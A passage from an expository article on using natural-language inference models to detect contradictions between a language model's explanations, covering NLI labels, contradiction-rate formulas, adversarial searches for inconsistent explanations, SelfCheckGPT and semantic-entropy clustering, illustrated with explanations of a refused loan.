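# Natural-language inference for detecting contradiction between explanations

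## How an NLI model compares two explanations

Natural-language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers first used it to test language understanding, under the name "recognising textual entailment". NLI classifiers are now also used as measuring tools. For example, if someone asks a language model twice why it refused a loan, it may give two different short justifications, and an NLI model offers an easy way to check whether they contradict each other.

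An explanation, which many papers call a rationale, is free text that a model or a person gives to justify a decision (an answer, label or verdict). The distinction matters because two explanations can conflict even when the decision is the same, or look alike even when the decisions differ.

### Where the pairs come from

The simplest way to get pairs of explanations is to ask one model the same question several times. Language models usually draw each next word at random from a probability distribution, so ten runs can produce ten different explanations of a single decision. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) splits most of the measures researchers apply to such samples into two parts. An operator, such as an NLI model, compares the texts two at a time and fills a table $S$, where $S_{ij}$ records how text $i$ relates to text $j$. An aggregator $F$ then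 reduces the table to one number, $U = F(S)$. Two researchers with identical NLI labels can therefore report quite different amounts of agreement if they use different aggregators.

Variation among samples does not by itself indicate an error. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) simulated credit scores from a known formula with four inputs, trained several kinds of model on them, all with low error, and applied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its input features. The explanations differed between models. Credit utilisation had slightly more weight than past delinquencies in the true formula (25 against 24 on SHAP's scale), but less in the explanation of one neural network (22.6 against 25.4). Li attributes the differences to finite data, which support several explanations equally well. The parallel with sampled text is loose, since these explanations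 were numbers and came from different models, but it suggests that a measure of agreement should allow for explanations that differ without either being wrong.

In other work the input changes between the two explanations. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) describes consistency in earlier research as whether a model explains similar examples in consistent ways. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model that answers two questions about the same photograph. It answers yes when asked whether the image contains an animal, because there is a dog, and no when asked whether it contains a Husky, because there is no dog.

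Camburu and colleagues then searched for such pairs. They took a model that explains its own answers, turned each explanation into statements inconsistent with it (by deleting a "not", for instance), and trained a second model to generate inputs that might lead the first to produce one of those statements. Starting from 9,824 test items, they found 1,044 inconsistent pairs, or 540 without duplicates. In one pair, the model's first explanation was that people snowboard outside, and its second was that they do not. Camburu and colleagues counted a pair only when the new explanation exactly matched a prepared statement, and they suggested that a trained model could take over this check, which is roughly what NLI models now do.

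Contradictions are harder to detect when the decisions are opposite. In another example from Camburu and colleagues, a recommender system advises a user against one film because it is a horror movie, and recommends another film to the same user because it is a horror movie. The two explanations are nearly identical, and neither rules out the other. The conflict appears only when the explanations are read together with the decisions, so an NLI model that receives the explanations alone will probably miss it.

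Finally, researchers compare a model's explanation with a human one. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people and twelve language models compare pairs of responses to the same instruction, pick the better one or call a tie, and justify the choice on five criteria. The verdicts often differed. When a language model addressed all five criteria in one answer, an NLI model gave its sentences a mean contradiction score of 12.9% against the human rationale if the verdicts disagreed, and 7.1% if they agreed. The difference is in the expected direction, but both scores are low. People and models that reach different verdicts seem mostly to write explanations that do not contradict each other, though Mikhailov and colleagues did not check these particular scores against human judgement.

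### The three labels and the sentences behind them

An NLI model takes two texts, a premise followed by a hypothesis, and labels the hypothesis on the assumption that the premise is true. The label is entailment if a reader would then take the hypothesis to be true, contradiction if they would take it to be false, and neutral if the premise neither supports the hypothesis nor rules it out.

In practice, the meaning of these words depends on the instructions that annotators received. For the Stanford corpus SNLI, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample answers were that there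 are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction). Workers could use both the caption and their knowledge of the world. Entailment here means what a sensible person would infer, which is looser than deduction.

SNLI contains 570,152 pairs. MultiNLI has a larger vocabulary and contains 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English, including telephone calls, government reports and travel guides. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) asked for an entailed hypothesis that is "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true". The word "whenever" makes the relation directional, so a premise can entail a hypothesis without the hypothesis entailing the premise.

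Nearly all of this material is single sentences. The average SNLI premise has 14.1 tokens (roughly, words) and the average hypothesis 8.3, while MultiNLI premises average 22.3. Explanations tend to be longer. In PRIMEAPE, human rationales average 29.5 tokens and the models' rationales about 33 or 65, depending on the prompt. An NLI model comparing explanations therefore often works on longer texts than those it was trained on, and NLI models are known to make errors on long text.

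The mix of labels is unusual too. Each worker wrote one hypothesis per label, so about a third of the pairs are contradictions. Contradictions are much rarer in text that wasn't written to order. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) reports 72 in an older set of 800 test pairs, which NIST, the US standards institute, labelled under the paper's guidelines. The training frequencies are therefore a poor guide to how often two explanations will conflict.

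### From two texts to three probabilities

NLI models are usually cross-encoders, which *Augmented SBERT* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2020) defines as networks that receive both texts at once and apply attention across them. Attention lets the representation of each token draw on those of the others. A bi-encoder instead turns each text into a vector separately, then compares the vectors. It is much faster, taking about 5 seconds to group 10,000 sentences by similarity, compared with about 65 hours for a cross-encoder. But it is usually less accurate, and the standard comparison of two vectors gives the same value in either order, so it cannot show that one text entails another but not the reverse.

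Speed matters less for explanations, because there are few of them. A set of $n$ texts has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and testing a pair in both directions takes two runs, so ten explanations take 90 runs.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set out the design that most cross-encoders still follow. A run goes like this:

1. The software joins the two texts into one sequence. A classification marker comes first, then the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and another separator. Each token also carries a learned vector for the text it belongs to and another for its position.
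2. The sequence passes through a stack of attention layers, 24 in the larger version of BERT. Every layer recomputes the vector of each token from the tokens of both texts, so that "too low" in the premise can affect the vector for "high enough" in the hypothesis.
3. The network takes the final vector at the classification marker, $C$, with $H$ numbers in it (1,024 in the larger version), and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ with one row per label. The result is three raw scores, called logits: $z = CW^{\top}$.
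4. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that the logits for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 4, 1 and −1. The softmax gives 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%, so the model's label is entailment. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the label that the annotators chose. Only $W$ is new at this stage, and it has about three thousand numbers in the larger version. All the other weights start from BERT's earlier training on books and Wikipedia. Some details vary between papers. For example, *Multi-Perspective Inferrer* (2019) averages the final vectors of all the tokens, while Devlin and colleagues use only the vector at the marker. Since the three probabilities have to add up to one, the model has no separate output for unrelated texts and must give them one of the three labels, ideally neutral.

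Hugging Face's *nli-deberta-v3-large* is a ready-made cross-encoder of this kind, built on a later relative of BERT. It was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, and Hugging Face's *Cross-Encoder for Natural Language Inference* reports an accuracy of 92.20% on the SNLI test set and 90.49% on MultiNLI genres absent from the training data. These figures are high, but they are for sentence pairs of the kind the model trained on. The model returns its scores in the order contradiction, entailment, neutral. Another model, Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli*, uses the order entailment, neutral, contradiction. Anyone who switches from the first model to the second without changing the list of label names will record every entailment as a contradiction.

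The order of the two texts also matters. In an example from *Natural Language Inference*, part of the documentation for the Sentence Transformers software library, the premise that a man is eating pizza entails the hypothesis that a man eats something. In the reverse order, the correct label is neutral, because he might be eating soup.

Entailment between two explanations depends partly on their lengths, because a longer text contains more from which something can follow and more that the other text has to entail. Mikhailov and colleagues measured how far the human rationale entails the model's sentences, which they call support, and how far the model's rationale entails the human sentences, which they call coverage. For Claude Sonnet 4, support averaged 16.8% and coverage 39.3%. When a change of prompt doubled the length of the models' rationales, support fell from 22.5% to 12.7%, while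 coverage rose slightly, from 29.4% to 31.1%.

Some researchers deliberately remove the asymmetry. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) compares model explanations with reference meanings in both directions and keeps the higher entailment probability to reduce the effect of wordiness and paraphrase. That seems reasonable for its purpose, but the score no longer shows which text contained more information.

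### Two readings of contradiction

Under a strict logical definition, two sentences contradict each other if they are not both true in any possible world. De Marneffe and colleagues thought this too narrow to be useful and proposed a looser definition, closer to ordinary intuition, in which two sentences contradict each other if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". In their example, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" could both be true if each owned a boat, but most readers would take them as conflicting reports of one sale.

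The looser reading depends on assuming that both texts concern the same event. A sentence that gives the diameter of Pluto's moon as about 25 miles does not contradict one that gives the diameter of Titan as 5,100 kilometres, because they describe different moons. But a sentence that places Kennedy's murder in Texas does contradict one that places it in Washington, because Kennedy was murdered only once. De Marneffe and colleagues therefore treat matching noun phrases as referring to the same thing unless there is clear evidence against it.

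Bowman and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. The statements that a boat sank in the Pacific and that a boat sank in the Atlantic contradict each other only if they describe the same event. If annotators never assume a shared event, they will find almost no contradictions except those involving universal claims. If they always assume one, the statement that Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the Supreme Court contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today". Bowman and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by tying both sentences to a single photograph.

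NLI models now learn this assumption. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. Both could easily be true on the same afternoon, but all five annotators labeled the pair a contradiction because one photo cannot show both. Sentence Transformers uses the same pair to demonstrate the contradiction label.

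The same-event assumption is harmless for repeated explanations of one decision, because there is one applicant and one file. It can fail when the explanations are for different but related inputs. "The income is too low" and "the income is high enough" conflict if they describe one person but are compatible if they describe two, and an NLI model that receives only these sentences has no information about which case applies. Camburu and colleagues distinguish inconsistencies that depend on context from those that don't. Explanations that disagree about whether there is a dog in the image are inconsistent only if the image is the same, while "A woman is a person" and "A woman is not a person" are inconsistent whatever inputs produced them.

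### Four explanations of one refused loan

A small example makes the labels easier to compare. In the United States, as Li notes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act obliges a lender that refuses a loan to give the applicant a specific reason. Suppose that a bank's model refuses an application and that four requests for the reason produce four explanations:

- **A:** The applicant's income is too low.
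- **B:** The applicant's income is too low and the applicant changed jobs twice this year.
- **C:** The applicant's credit history is too short.
- **D:** The applicant's income is high enough but the credit history is too short.

Four explanations make six pairs and twelve ordered comparisons. A faultless NLI model would label them as follows.

| Pair | First text as premise, second as hypothesis | Second text as premise, first as hypothesis |
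|---|---|---|
| A and B | neutral | entailment |
| A and C | neutral | neutral |
| A and D | contradiction | contradiction |
| B and C | neutral | neutral |
| B and D | contradiction | contradiction |
| C and D | neutral | entailment |

The labels for B and D, which each make two claims, follow from rules that Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, use to build the label of a hypothesis out of its single claims. The premise entails the hypothesis only if it entails every claim in it. It contradicts the hypothesis if it contradicts at least one claim. In the remaining cases the label is neutral. With A as premise and B as hypothesis, the claim about income follows but the claim about jobs does not, so the label is neutral. With A as premise and D as hypothesis, the short credit history is an open question, but A contradicts the claim that the income is high enough, and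 that settles it. (The rules are not watertight as logic. A premise that an applicant has one of two problems but not both contradicts the hypothesis that he has both, although it contradicts neither claim alone. Nothing of that sort occurs among these four.)

In both pairs where entailment appears, it holds in only one direction, from the text with more claims to the text with fewer. Contradiction holds in both directions because it is logically symmetric. However, an NLI model processes the two orders as different inputs, and its design doesn't guarantee the same answer for both.

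The table depends on two assumptions. The first is that "too low" and "high enough" refer to the same income and the same threshold; otherwise, A and D could both be true. The second is that none of the explanations claims to be complete. A and C are compatible as written, but they would conflict if A said that income was the *only* problem.

The decision is a refusal in all four cases, so a check that compared only the decisions would find complete agreement. But the explanations suggest different remedies to the applicant. The obvious one is to earn more after A and to wait after D.

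## The view that only contradiction is disagreement

The simplest way to measure agreement with NLI labels is to count only contradictions as disagreement. Explanations A and B of the refused loan differ in detail, and A and C name different problems, but a bank could consistently give all three, so on this view they agree. Only D introduces a disagreement, because the income is high enough according to D but too low according to A.

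There is a good case for the lenient view that only contradiction is disagreement. Anyone who explains a decision leaves out most of what went into it, so two honest explanations of the same decision will often mention different things. Random sampling in language models adds further variation. A score that counted every difference as disagreement would partly measure length and wording, and it would penalise a model for giving an applicant different true reasons on two occasions.

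Contradictions are also informative in a way that other differences aren't. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, point out that two contradictory sentences cannot both be correct. At least one of them is false, and a reader can know this without looking anything up. A neutral pair supports no such conclusion. In the contradictory pairs that they collected from ChatGPT, both sentences were false 63.1% of the time. (The guarantee is strict only for strict logical contradiction. On the looser reading that NLI annotators use, it is merely very probable that one sentence is false.)

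Explanations that don't contradict each other can still be entirely wrong because, as Mündler and colleagues note, a language model can repeat the same false statement consistently. Defenders of the view can accept this, since they claim only that a contradiction is a sign of trouble. But when researchers report the score as "agreement" or "consistency", readers will take a low number of contradictions as positive evidence.

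### The contradiction rate

The contradiction rate is the share of explanation pairs that an NLI model labels as contradiction. For $n$ explanations,

$$R = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is 1 if explanations $i$ and $j$ contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The four loan explanations make six pairs. A contradicts D and B contradicts D, so $R$ is 2/6, or 33%. The remaining four pairs all count as agreeing, although they are quite different from one another: B entails A and D entails C, while C has no claim in common with A or B.

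The formula leaves open several choices about how a pair of texts becomes a 0 or a 1. An NLI model gives two results per pair, one for each order. Suppose the contradiction probability is 0.62 with A as the premise and 0.41 with D as the premise, and the threshold is 0.5. The pair counts as a contradiction if one direction is enough, but not if both must pass. Averaging the two gives 0.515, which is just above the threshold. Contradiction is logically symmetric, so logic gives no reason to prefer one order. Requiring both directions to pass protects against isolated errors, but misses any contradiction that the model detects in only one order.

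Whether a pair counts as a contradiction also depends on the threshold. With three labels, the most probable one can have a probability barely above one third. Probabilities of 0.28 for entailment, 0.32 for neutral and 0.40 for contradiction produce the label "contradiction", even though the other two labels total 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude this pair. Researchers can instead average the contradiction probabilities without a threshold, but an average of 10% could come from one certain contradiction in ten pairs or from ten pairs with a 10% probability each.

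The result also depends on whether we take the mean over pairs, which is 33% for the loan, or the maximum, which is 100%. The maximum seems to fit the view better, since one contradiction is enough to show that something is wrong. But adding explanations can raise the maximum but never lower it, so it is a poor way to compare a model sampled five times with one sampled twenty times.

The mean has a less obvious quirk. Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ explanations state that the income is too low, and the others state that it is high enough. The number of contradictory pairs is $k(n-k)$. If one explanation in ten dissents, that makes 9 pairs out of 45, or 20%. If the ten split evenly, it makes 25 out of 45, or 56%, and no other division into two camps gives a higher rate. For large $n$ this ceiling approaches 50%:

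$$\frac{n^2/4}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{n}{2(n-1)} \to \frac{1}{2}$$

The rate reaches 100% only if every explanation contradicts every other, as when ten explanations each state a different figure for the same income. On a yes-or-no question, a rate of about 50% can mean that the model's explanations are as divided as possible, but it is easy to misread as a middling result.

### Searching for contradictory explanations

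Researchers looked for contradictory explanations before they had a standard NLI score for them. Camburu and colleagues call two explanations inconsistent if their arguments about the inputs and the model's predictions contradict each other. This definition is broader than contradiction between two texts because it includes the predictions. It covers the two film recommendations that both cite horror, which would count as agreement if the contradiction rate were computed on the texts alone.

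To search for such pairs, they divided each input $x$ into a context $x_c$, which stays fixed, and a variable part $x_v$, which the search can change. For questions about a photograph, the photograph is the context and the question varies. For explanations that consist of general knowledge, such as "a woman is a person", the context can be empty.

The model under test was itself doing NLI. It read a premise and a hypothesis from SNLI and wrote an explanation of how they relate, and a separate network then predicted the label from the explanation alone. It had learned to do this from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations written by people. The premise served as the context and the hypothesis as the variable part. The search had four steps:

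1. Train a reverse model that takes a premise and an explanation and generates a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
2. For each explanation that the original model gives on the test set, prepare a list of statements inconsistent with it. Some come from deleting "not" or "n't". Others come from moving the content into a phrase typical of another label, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
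3. Give the reverse model the premise and one of these statements, and collect the new hypothesis.
4. Run the original model on the premise and the new hypothesis, and check whether its explanation matches a statement on the list word for word.

Camburu and colleagues had to discard a test item when an explanation contained no negation and fitted no template, which happened for only 2.6% of the test set. They examined 100 of the 540 distinct pairs by hand and judged 82% of the generated hypotheses realistic. Applying that rate to all 540 pairs leaves about 443, a success rate of about 4.5% on the 9,824 test items.

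This figure is calculated per test item rather than per pair, and it comes from a search designed to provoke contradictions, so it is not a contradiction rate. When Camburu and colleagues scanned explanations by hand in three experiments, they found no contradictions. But the exact match in step 4 misses every contradiction in slightly different words, so the search probably found fewer than it provoked.

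A trained NLI model, however, would have labeled some pairs differently from the templates. The templates treat explanations for different labels as conflicting because the labels exclude each other. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" and "eating implies sleeping" do contradict each other. But a typical explanation for the neutral label has the form "Just because X, doesn't mean Y", and "one cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" entails that eating doesn't mean sleeping. An NLI model should label that pair as entailment in one direction. The two explanations conflict only in that they justify different labels.

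In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) kept the general design but prepared the inconsistent statements differently. The earlier templates had needed manual work for each dataset and missed simple conflicts between antonyms. The new rules add or delete a negation, replace an adjective or adverb with its antonym, or replace the last noun with an unrelated one ("human" with "plant", for instance). The replacements come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts.

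Jang and colleagues tried this on three models that explain their answers, NILE, CAGE and WT5-base. They used e-SNLI and Cos-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense. In Cos-E, the question and the correct answer stay fixed and the wrong answers vary. Their success rate is the share of test items for which the search finds at least one contradictory partner:

| Model and dataset | Quality of explanations (0 to 1) | Success rate | Success rate after adding background facts |
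|---|---|---|---|
| NILE, e-SNLI | 0.80 | 3.13% | 2.42% |
| WT5-base, e-SNLI | 0.76 | 12.88% | 11.45% |
| WT5-base, Cos-E | 0.55 | 0.95% | 0.84% |
| CAGE, Cos-E | 0.43 | 0.42% | 0.11% |

The e-SNLI rates allow for unnatural hypotheses, since Jang and colleagues judged about 81.5% of a sample to be natural.

On WT5-base and e-SNLI, the older search took ten days, tried about 24 million statements and succeeded on 2.19% of the items. The new one took 40 minutes, tried about 88,000 and succeeded on 12.88%. The model was the same, but it looked almost six times as inconsistent, so the number of contradictions researchers find depends heavily on how they search. Asking the same question ten times involves no search, so even if the ten answers rarely contradict each other, a slightly different question might still elicit the opposite claim.

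The table also supports measuring contradiction separately from quality. On Cos-E, human annotators rated WT5-base's explanations as better justifications than CAGE's, but the search found contradictions for more than twice as many items with WT5-base. The last column shows the results when Jang and colleagues added related facts from ConceptNet to each input before the model answered. The success rate fell in all four cases, although the fall for WT5-base on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. These results cover only short explanations, because Jang and colleagues knew of no dataset with long ones.

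### What a clash reveals about the model

A contradiction between a model's explanations means that at least one explanation misdescribes how the model decided, or that the model decided badly in at least one case. The contradiction alone doesn't show which. Camburu and colleagues argue that it goes too far to conclude from a contradiction that the explanations are made up.

In their example of the animal and the Husky, the model may have detected the dog when processing the image with the first question but not with the second. Both explanations would then be accurate, and the decision would be at fault. Or the model may have decided sensibly both times but produced an explanation that had little to do with its decision process. Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), presents consistency checks as a way to test whether explanations faithfully describe the decision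 process, and gives the same caveat.

The possibilities seem to narrow a little when a model explains one decision repeatedly. Suppose the bank's model refuses the application once and then explains the refusal four times. If that decision compared one income with one threshold, A and D cannot both describe it accurately, so at least one explanation is unfaithful. But if the bank runs the whole procedure four times, each run produces a new decision with its own explanation. The model may then have treated the income as too low in one run and as high enough in another, and both explanations may be faithful. The NLI labels would be the same in both cases, so the diagnosis depends on how the researcher collected the explanations.

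### SelfCheckGPT and the missing neutral label

A trained NLI model took over the detection of contradictions in research on hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model that knows a fact will tend to repeat it, while invented facts will vary from one sample to the next and may contradict each other. They tried five ways of comparing the samples. The NLI version works as follows:

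1. Generate a main response at temperature 0, a setting that removes the randomness, and 20 further samples with the same prompt at temperature 1.
2. Split the main response into sentences $r_1, r_2, \ldots$
3. Pair every sentence with every sample. The whole sampled passage $S^n$ is the premise and the single sentence $r_i$ is the hypothesis.
4. Run an NLI model on the pair (Manakul and colleagues used DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on MultiNLI) and keep only the logits for entailment, $z_e$, and contradiction, $z_c$:

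$$P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}$$

5. Average over the $N$ samples:

$$S_{\text{NLI}}(i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

For a score of the whole response, they average over its sentences.

The unusual part is step 4, where the neutral logit disappears from the denominator. Suppose that the logits are −1 for entailment, 4 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. An ordinary softmax over all three gives 0.7%, 97.6% and 1.8%, so the pair is clearly neutral and the contradiction probability is about 0.02. The SelfCheckGPT formula gives

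$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{-1} + e^{0}} = \frac{1}{1.37} = 0.73.$$

A pair that the NLI model labels neutral with near certainty thus comes out as probably contradictory. The formula calculates the probability of contradiction assuming that the pair is *not* neutral, so the score depends only on the difference between $z_c$ and $z_e$. If the entailment logit rises from −1 to 1, the pair is still neutral, with a probability of 94%, but the score drops to 0.27. For neutral pairs, then, the score depends on the relative probability of two unlikely labels. Manakul and colleagues note that their normalisation keeps the value between 0 and 1, but a softmax over three labels does that too.

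Dropping the neutral label may still suit their purpose. If twenty samples neither support nor contradict a sentence, the sentence is somewhat suspect as a statement of fact, and a score of 0.02 would not reflect this. Dropping the label works less well for explanations. Suppose loan explanation A is the sentence and B, C and D are the samples. B entails A and scores about 0, D contradicts A and scores about 1, and C is neutral. If C has the logits from the example, the average is (0 + 0.73 + 1)/3, or 0.58. With the ordinary contradiction probability, it is (0 + 0.02 + 1)/3, or 0.34. The whole difference comes from C, which on this view doesn't disagree with A. So anyone who holds that only contradiction is disagreement should keep the neutral class in the denominator.

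The order of the texts also affects the label. Because the sample is always the premise, a detail that appears only in the main response can make a pair neutral, but a detail that appears only in the sample cannot. The method therefore treats additions and omissions differently, even though contradiction is symmetric.

To test their scores, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% contained an error. They ranked the sentences by score and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, recall is the share of false sentences that are flagged, and the area summarises both over all thresholds. A random ranking would score 73.0%.

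The NLI version reached 92.5%. Manakul and colleagues also tested an LLM judge, a general language model asked whether each sample supported the sentence, and it did slightly better, at 93.4%. BERTScore, which measures how similar texts are using word vectors from a network like BERT, reached 82.0%. Because the judge needs much more computation, Manakul and colleagues suggested that NLI might be the most practical choice.

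A harder test excluded passages that were invented from beginning to end, and the task was to find only the worst sentences in the others. Random ranking scored 29.7%, NLI 45.2%, BERTScore 46.0% and the judge 53.2%, so NLI no longer had an advantage over BERTScore, which measures plain similarity. Even the good results are hard to attribute to contradiction, because the human labels concern truth and the score mixes contradiction with lack of support. A sentence could have scored high for either reason.

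### A version with all three classes

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets, include a detector under the same name that works differently. The sampled text is still the premise and the sentence still the hypothesis. But there are five samples instead of twenty, the NLI model is a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, and the contradiction probability $p_c$ comes from all three classes. The final step takes the maximum over sentences:

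$$s = \max_j \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_c(S^k, r_j)$$

This is much closer to the view that only contradiction is disagreement. Neutral pairs add almost nothing, and one sentence that contradicts the samples is enough to give the response a high score. If three sentences have average contradiction probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.60, the response scores the maximum, 0.60, whereas the mean would be 0.22. However, a single mistake by the NLI model can determine the score, and the chance of such a mistake grows with the number of claims. The 2023 and 2026 results for "SelfCheckGPT with NLI" also use different measures.

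Li and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false response scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 50% is chance. These are the averages over all datasets for the three detectors that compare sampled texts without using the model's own probabilities:

| Model that wrote the responses | NLI contradiction | BERTScore | Lexical similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.59% | 71.93% | 65.26% |
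| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.86% | 69.25% | 69.16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.48% | 59.33% | 60.91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.21% | 60.40% | 62.72% |

Contradiction is a modest signal of error, and on average it does not clearly outperform measures of surface similarity. It does outperform semantic entropy, a score based on mutual entailment, whose averages range from 58.41% to 62.06%.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions, the NLI detector scored between 82.57% and 92.01% for the four models. On TheoremQA, where the answers apply a mathematical or scientific theorem, it scored between 50.49% and 55.82%, which is hardly better than guessing. Quiz answers are short and address the same question directly, so two different answers will usually clash. But length can't fully explain the difference, because on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where the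 models also work step by step, the detector scored 83.26% for Llama-3.1-8B and 53.71% for Qwen3-14B. The detector also did less well on TriviaQA in a smaller test with Llama-3.3-70B, where it scored 72.00%.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. GPT-4o-mini decided which responses were false by comparing them with reference answers, and Li and colleagues describe its labels as a scalable substitute for human judgement. They also use a common rule to set the direction of scores that could point either way. None of the AUROC values in their main comparison falls below 50%, although a useless detector should score below 50% about as often as above it. Values in the low fifties are therefore probably best read as no signal. As with SelfCheckGPT, the test was whether the score finds false responses, not whether two explanations agree.

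In a timing test with Llama-3.2-3B, the NLI detector took 441.1 seconds per 100 examples. Perplexity, which needs only the probabilities that the model gave to its own words, took 4.5 seconds and had about the same AUROC (77.3% against 77.0%). But nearly all of the NLI detector's time went into generating the five samples, since lexical similarity took 435.3 seconds on the same samples. For researchers who have already collected repeated explanations, the NLI comparisons add only a few seconds per 100 examples.

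### Contradiction needs a shared subject

Two texts can contradict each other only if they address the same point, and repeated explanations often don't. Mündler and colleagues measured how much this matters, though for encyclopedic descriptions rather than explanations. They had language models describe 30 people, places and other subjects, then write a second version of each of their own sentences. To keep the second version on the same subject, a small program extracted a relation from the original sentence, such as "he; was born; 1955", and deleted the last part. Given the preceding text, the model then wrote a sentence that filled the gap.

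With this method, they found contradictions for 17.7% of the sentences by ChatGPT, 15.7% of those by GPT-4 and 22.9% of those by Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. They also tried other prompts on ChatGPT:

| How ChatGPT produced the second sentence | Sentences with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Rephrase the first sentence | 0.2% |
| Continue the preceding text freely | 5.1% |
| Ask questions about the first sentence and answer them | 10.3% |
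| Fill the gap in the relation | 17.7% |

Rephrasing doesn't allow for contradiction, and free continuation often produces two sentences about different things. The same model therefore appears more than three times as contradictory when the prompt keeps it on the subject.

A request to explain a decision again is closer to free continuation than to filling a gap. It does not require explanation C to mention the applicant's income. A model could get a contradiction rate of zero by naming a new problem each time, or by repeating that the application "did not meet the bank's criteria", which is compatible with almost anything. This is probably the most serious weakness of the contradiction rate as a measure of agreement, and a better NLI model would not fix it. Asking after each explanation whether the income was high enough would be closer to the gap-filling prompt, because every answer would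 have to address at least that one point.

Mündler and colleagues detected the contradictions with an LLM judge instead of an NLI model. The judge received both sentences and the text before them, explained whether the sentences contradicted each other, and then answered yes or no. With ChatGPT as the judge, precision was 84.2% and recall was 83.2%, which gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 83.7%. Asking for a yes or no without the explanation lowered F1 to 73.1%. The choice of judge made a larger difference. GPT-4 had an F1 of 86.5%, but Vicuna-13B had only 39.3% because it missed about three quarters of the contradictions.

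Mündler and colleagues also report that their judge clearly outperformed SelfCheckGPT, both at detecting contradictory pairs and at finding false sentences using 20 samples. However, they compared it only with the versions based on word frequencies, BERTScore and question answering, and left out the NLI version, which had come second only to the LLM judge in most of the tests by Manakul and colleagues. So the comparison, which covers models from 2023, gives no reason to think that a judge detects contradictions better than an NLI model does. The judge also had the advantage of the preceding text, which showed that both sentences were about the same person.

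## The view that agreement means each explanation entails the other

A bank's model can avoid contradicting itself by naming a new problem each time someone asks why it refused the loan. A stricter test of agreement would catch this. On the strict view, two explanations agree only if each entails the other, a relation known as mutual entailment. "The applicant's income is too low" and "the applicant does not earn enough" pass, because anyone who accepts either sentence has to accept the other. Explanations A and C name different problems, so they fail. (A model that keeps repeating one vague sentence still passes, since every sentence entails itself.)

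Mutual entailment is attractive because it depends on the content of explanations rather than their wording. Measures of word overlap tend to miss content. "The income is high enough" and "the income is not high enough" contradict each other but differ by one word, while two good paraphrases may share hardly any words. Requiring entailment in both directions also separates texts that are merely about the same topic, such as two different complaints about an applicant's finances. One direction would not be enough, because a long explanation that lists ten problems entails ten short ones that each give a single problem, and it would then agree with all of them even if they were unrelated to one another.

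The strict test does not use the contradiction label, so a neutral pair fails in the same way as a contradictory one. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) points out that the neutral label covers both pairs on unrelated subjects and pairs in which the hypothesis is simply more specific than the premise. A failed test therefore shows that two explanations differ in meaning, but it shows very little about how they differ.

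### Sorting texts into clusters

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, turned mutual entailment into a procedure for sorting a model's sampled answers into clusters, with one meaning per cluster. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, kept the procedure and revised the score that follows it. The sorting works like this:

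1. Sample $M$ texts from the model with the same prompt, and put the first one in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next text and pair it with the first member of an existing cluster. Place the question in front of both texts, then run the NLI model on the pair in both orders.
3. If both labels are entailment, add the text to that cluster and go on to the next text. Otherwise, try the next cluster.
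4. If the text matches no cluster, start a new one with it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every text has a cluster.

The question is included because short answers often aren't complete statements. "Paris" alone cannot entail that the capital of France is Paris, but it can after the question "What is the capital of France?". With explanations, the choice of question could change the labels. After "What was the reason for the refusal?", A reads as a claim that low income was *the* reason, which conflicts with C, but after "Name one problem with this application", A and C are compatible.

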